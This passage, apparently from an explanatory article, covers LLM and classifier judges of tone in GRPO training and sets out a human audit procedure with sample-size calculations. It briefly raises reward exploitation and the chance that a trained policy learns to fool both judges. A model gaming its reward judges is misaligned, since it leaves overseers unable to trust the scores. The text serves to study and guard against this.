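The classifier agreed with people less than QwQ-32B did but was over 100 times faster. It gave more than 90% of the large judge's gain on IFEval, 79% on FollowBench and 60% on CFBench. It therefore makes judging faster but doesn't make the reward more precise. Because it returns a probability, it can also give slightly different rewards to two equally warm letters, and GRPO may magnify that difference, as it could have done with the goblins.

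### Auditing a judge of tone

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, only people can show whether it worked for tone. An audit could follow these steps:

1. Collect the policy's current responses, one for each of a random set of prompts, because letters for the same prompt often share a fault.
2. Run the judge on them with the same prompt and settings as in training, including any other constraints in the call.
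3. Have a named panel, such as recent customers, label the letters without seeing the judge's verdicts. Fix the pass mark and the rule for settling disputes beforehand. Mix in some letters from earlier in training, so that raters can notice a gradual change, and ask them to note any phrase that keeps recurring.
4. Report violation recall and J beside precision, with margins of error, and keep tone separate from other constraints.
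5. Repeat the audit as the policy changes.

The number of violations in the sample determines how precisely the audit measures recall. If R is the true violation recall, a 95% margin of 5 points requires

n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / 0.05²

This is largest when R is 50%, where it gives 385 violations. A judge that catches 21% of violations, like Qwen3-32B in batch mode, needs only 255, but the developer doesn't know the recall in advance and should plan for 385. The panel has to label compliant letters too in order to find them:

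| Compliance rate | Letters to label for 385 violations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 770 |
| 70% | about 1,280 |
| 90% | 3,850 |

With 1,280 letters at 70% compliance, the margin for J is also about 5 points, because the sample includes nearly 900 compliant letters. If three people read each letter, the audit takes about 3,850 ratings. Labelling only the letters the judge rejected would take less work, but it would find none of the violations the judge missed.

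Better responses are harder to judge, so audits take more work as the policy improves, which is also when they matter more. In the medical run without dropout, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores and Claude's widened from 29 to 44 points during training, so an audit at the start would soon have been out of date. Two audits of 385 violations each can reliably detect a change in recall only if the change is more than about 7 points.

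Few developers could afford a human audit every 20 steps, which is how often Yang and colleagues used their second judge. A stronger LLM could do the frequent checks, and the developer would have reason to bring the next human audit forward if the gap between the two judges' scores widened. The developer should still schedule some audits in advance, in case the policy learns to fool both judges.

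The developer could also tune the judge on letters labelled in past audits and test it on letters from the next one. Eight audits of 1,280 letters each would produce about 10,000 labelled letters, slightly more than Janusko and colleagues used to tune their judges.
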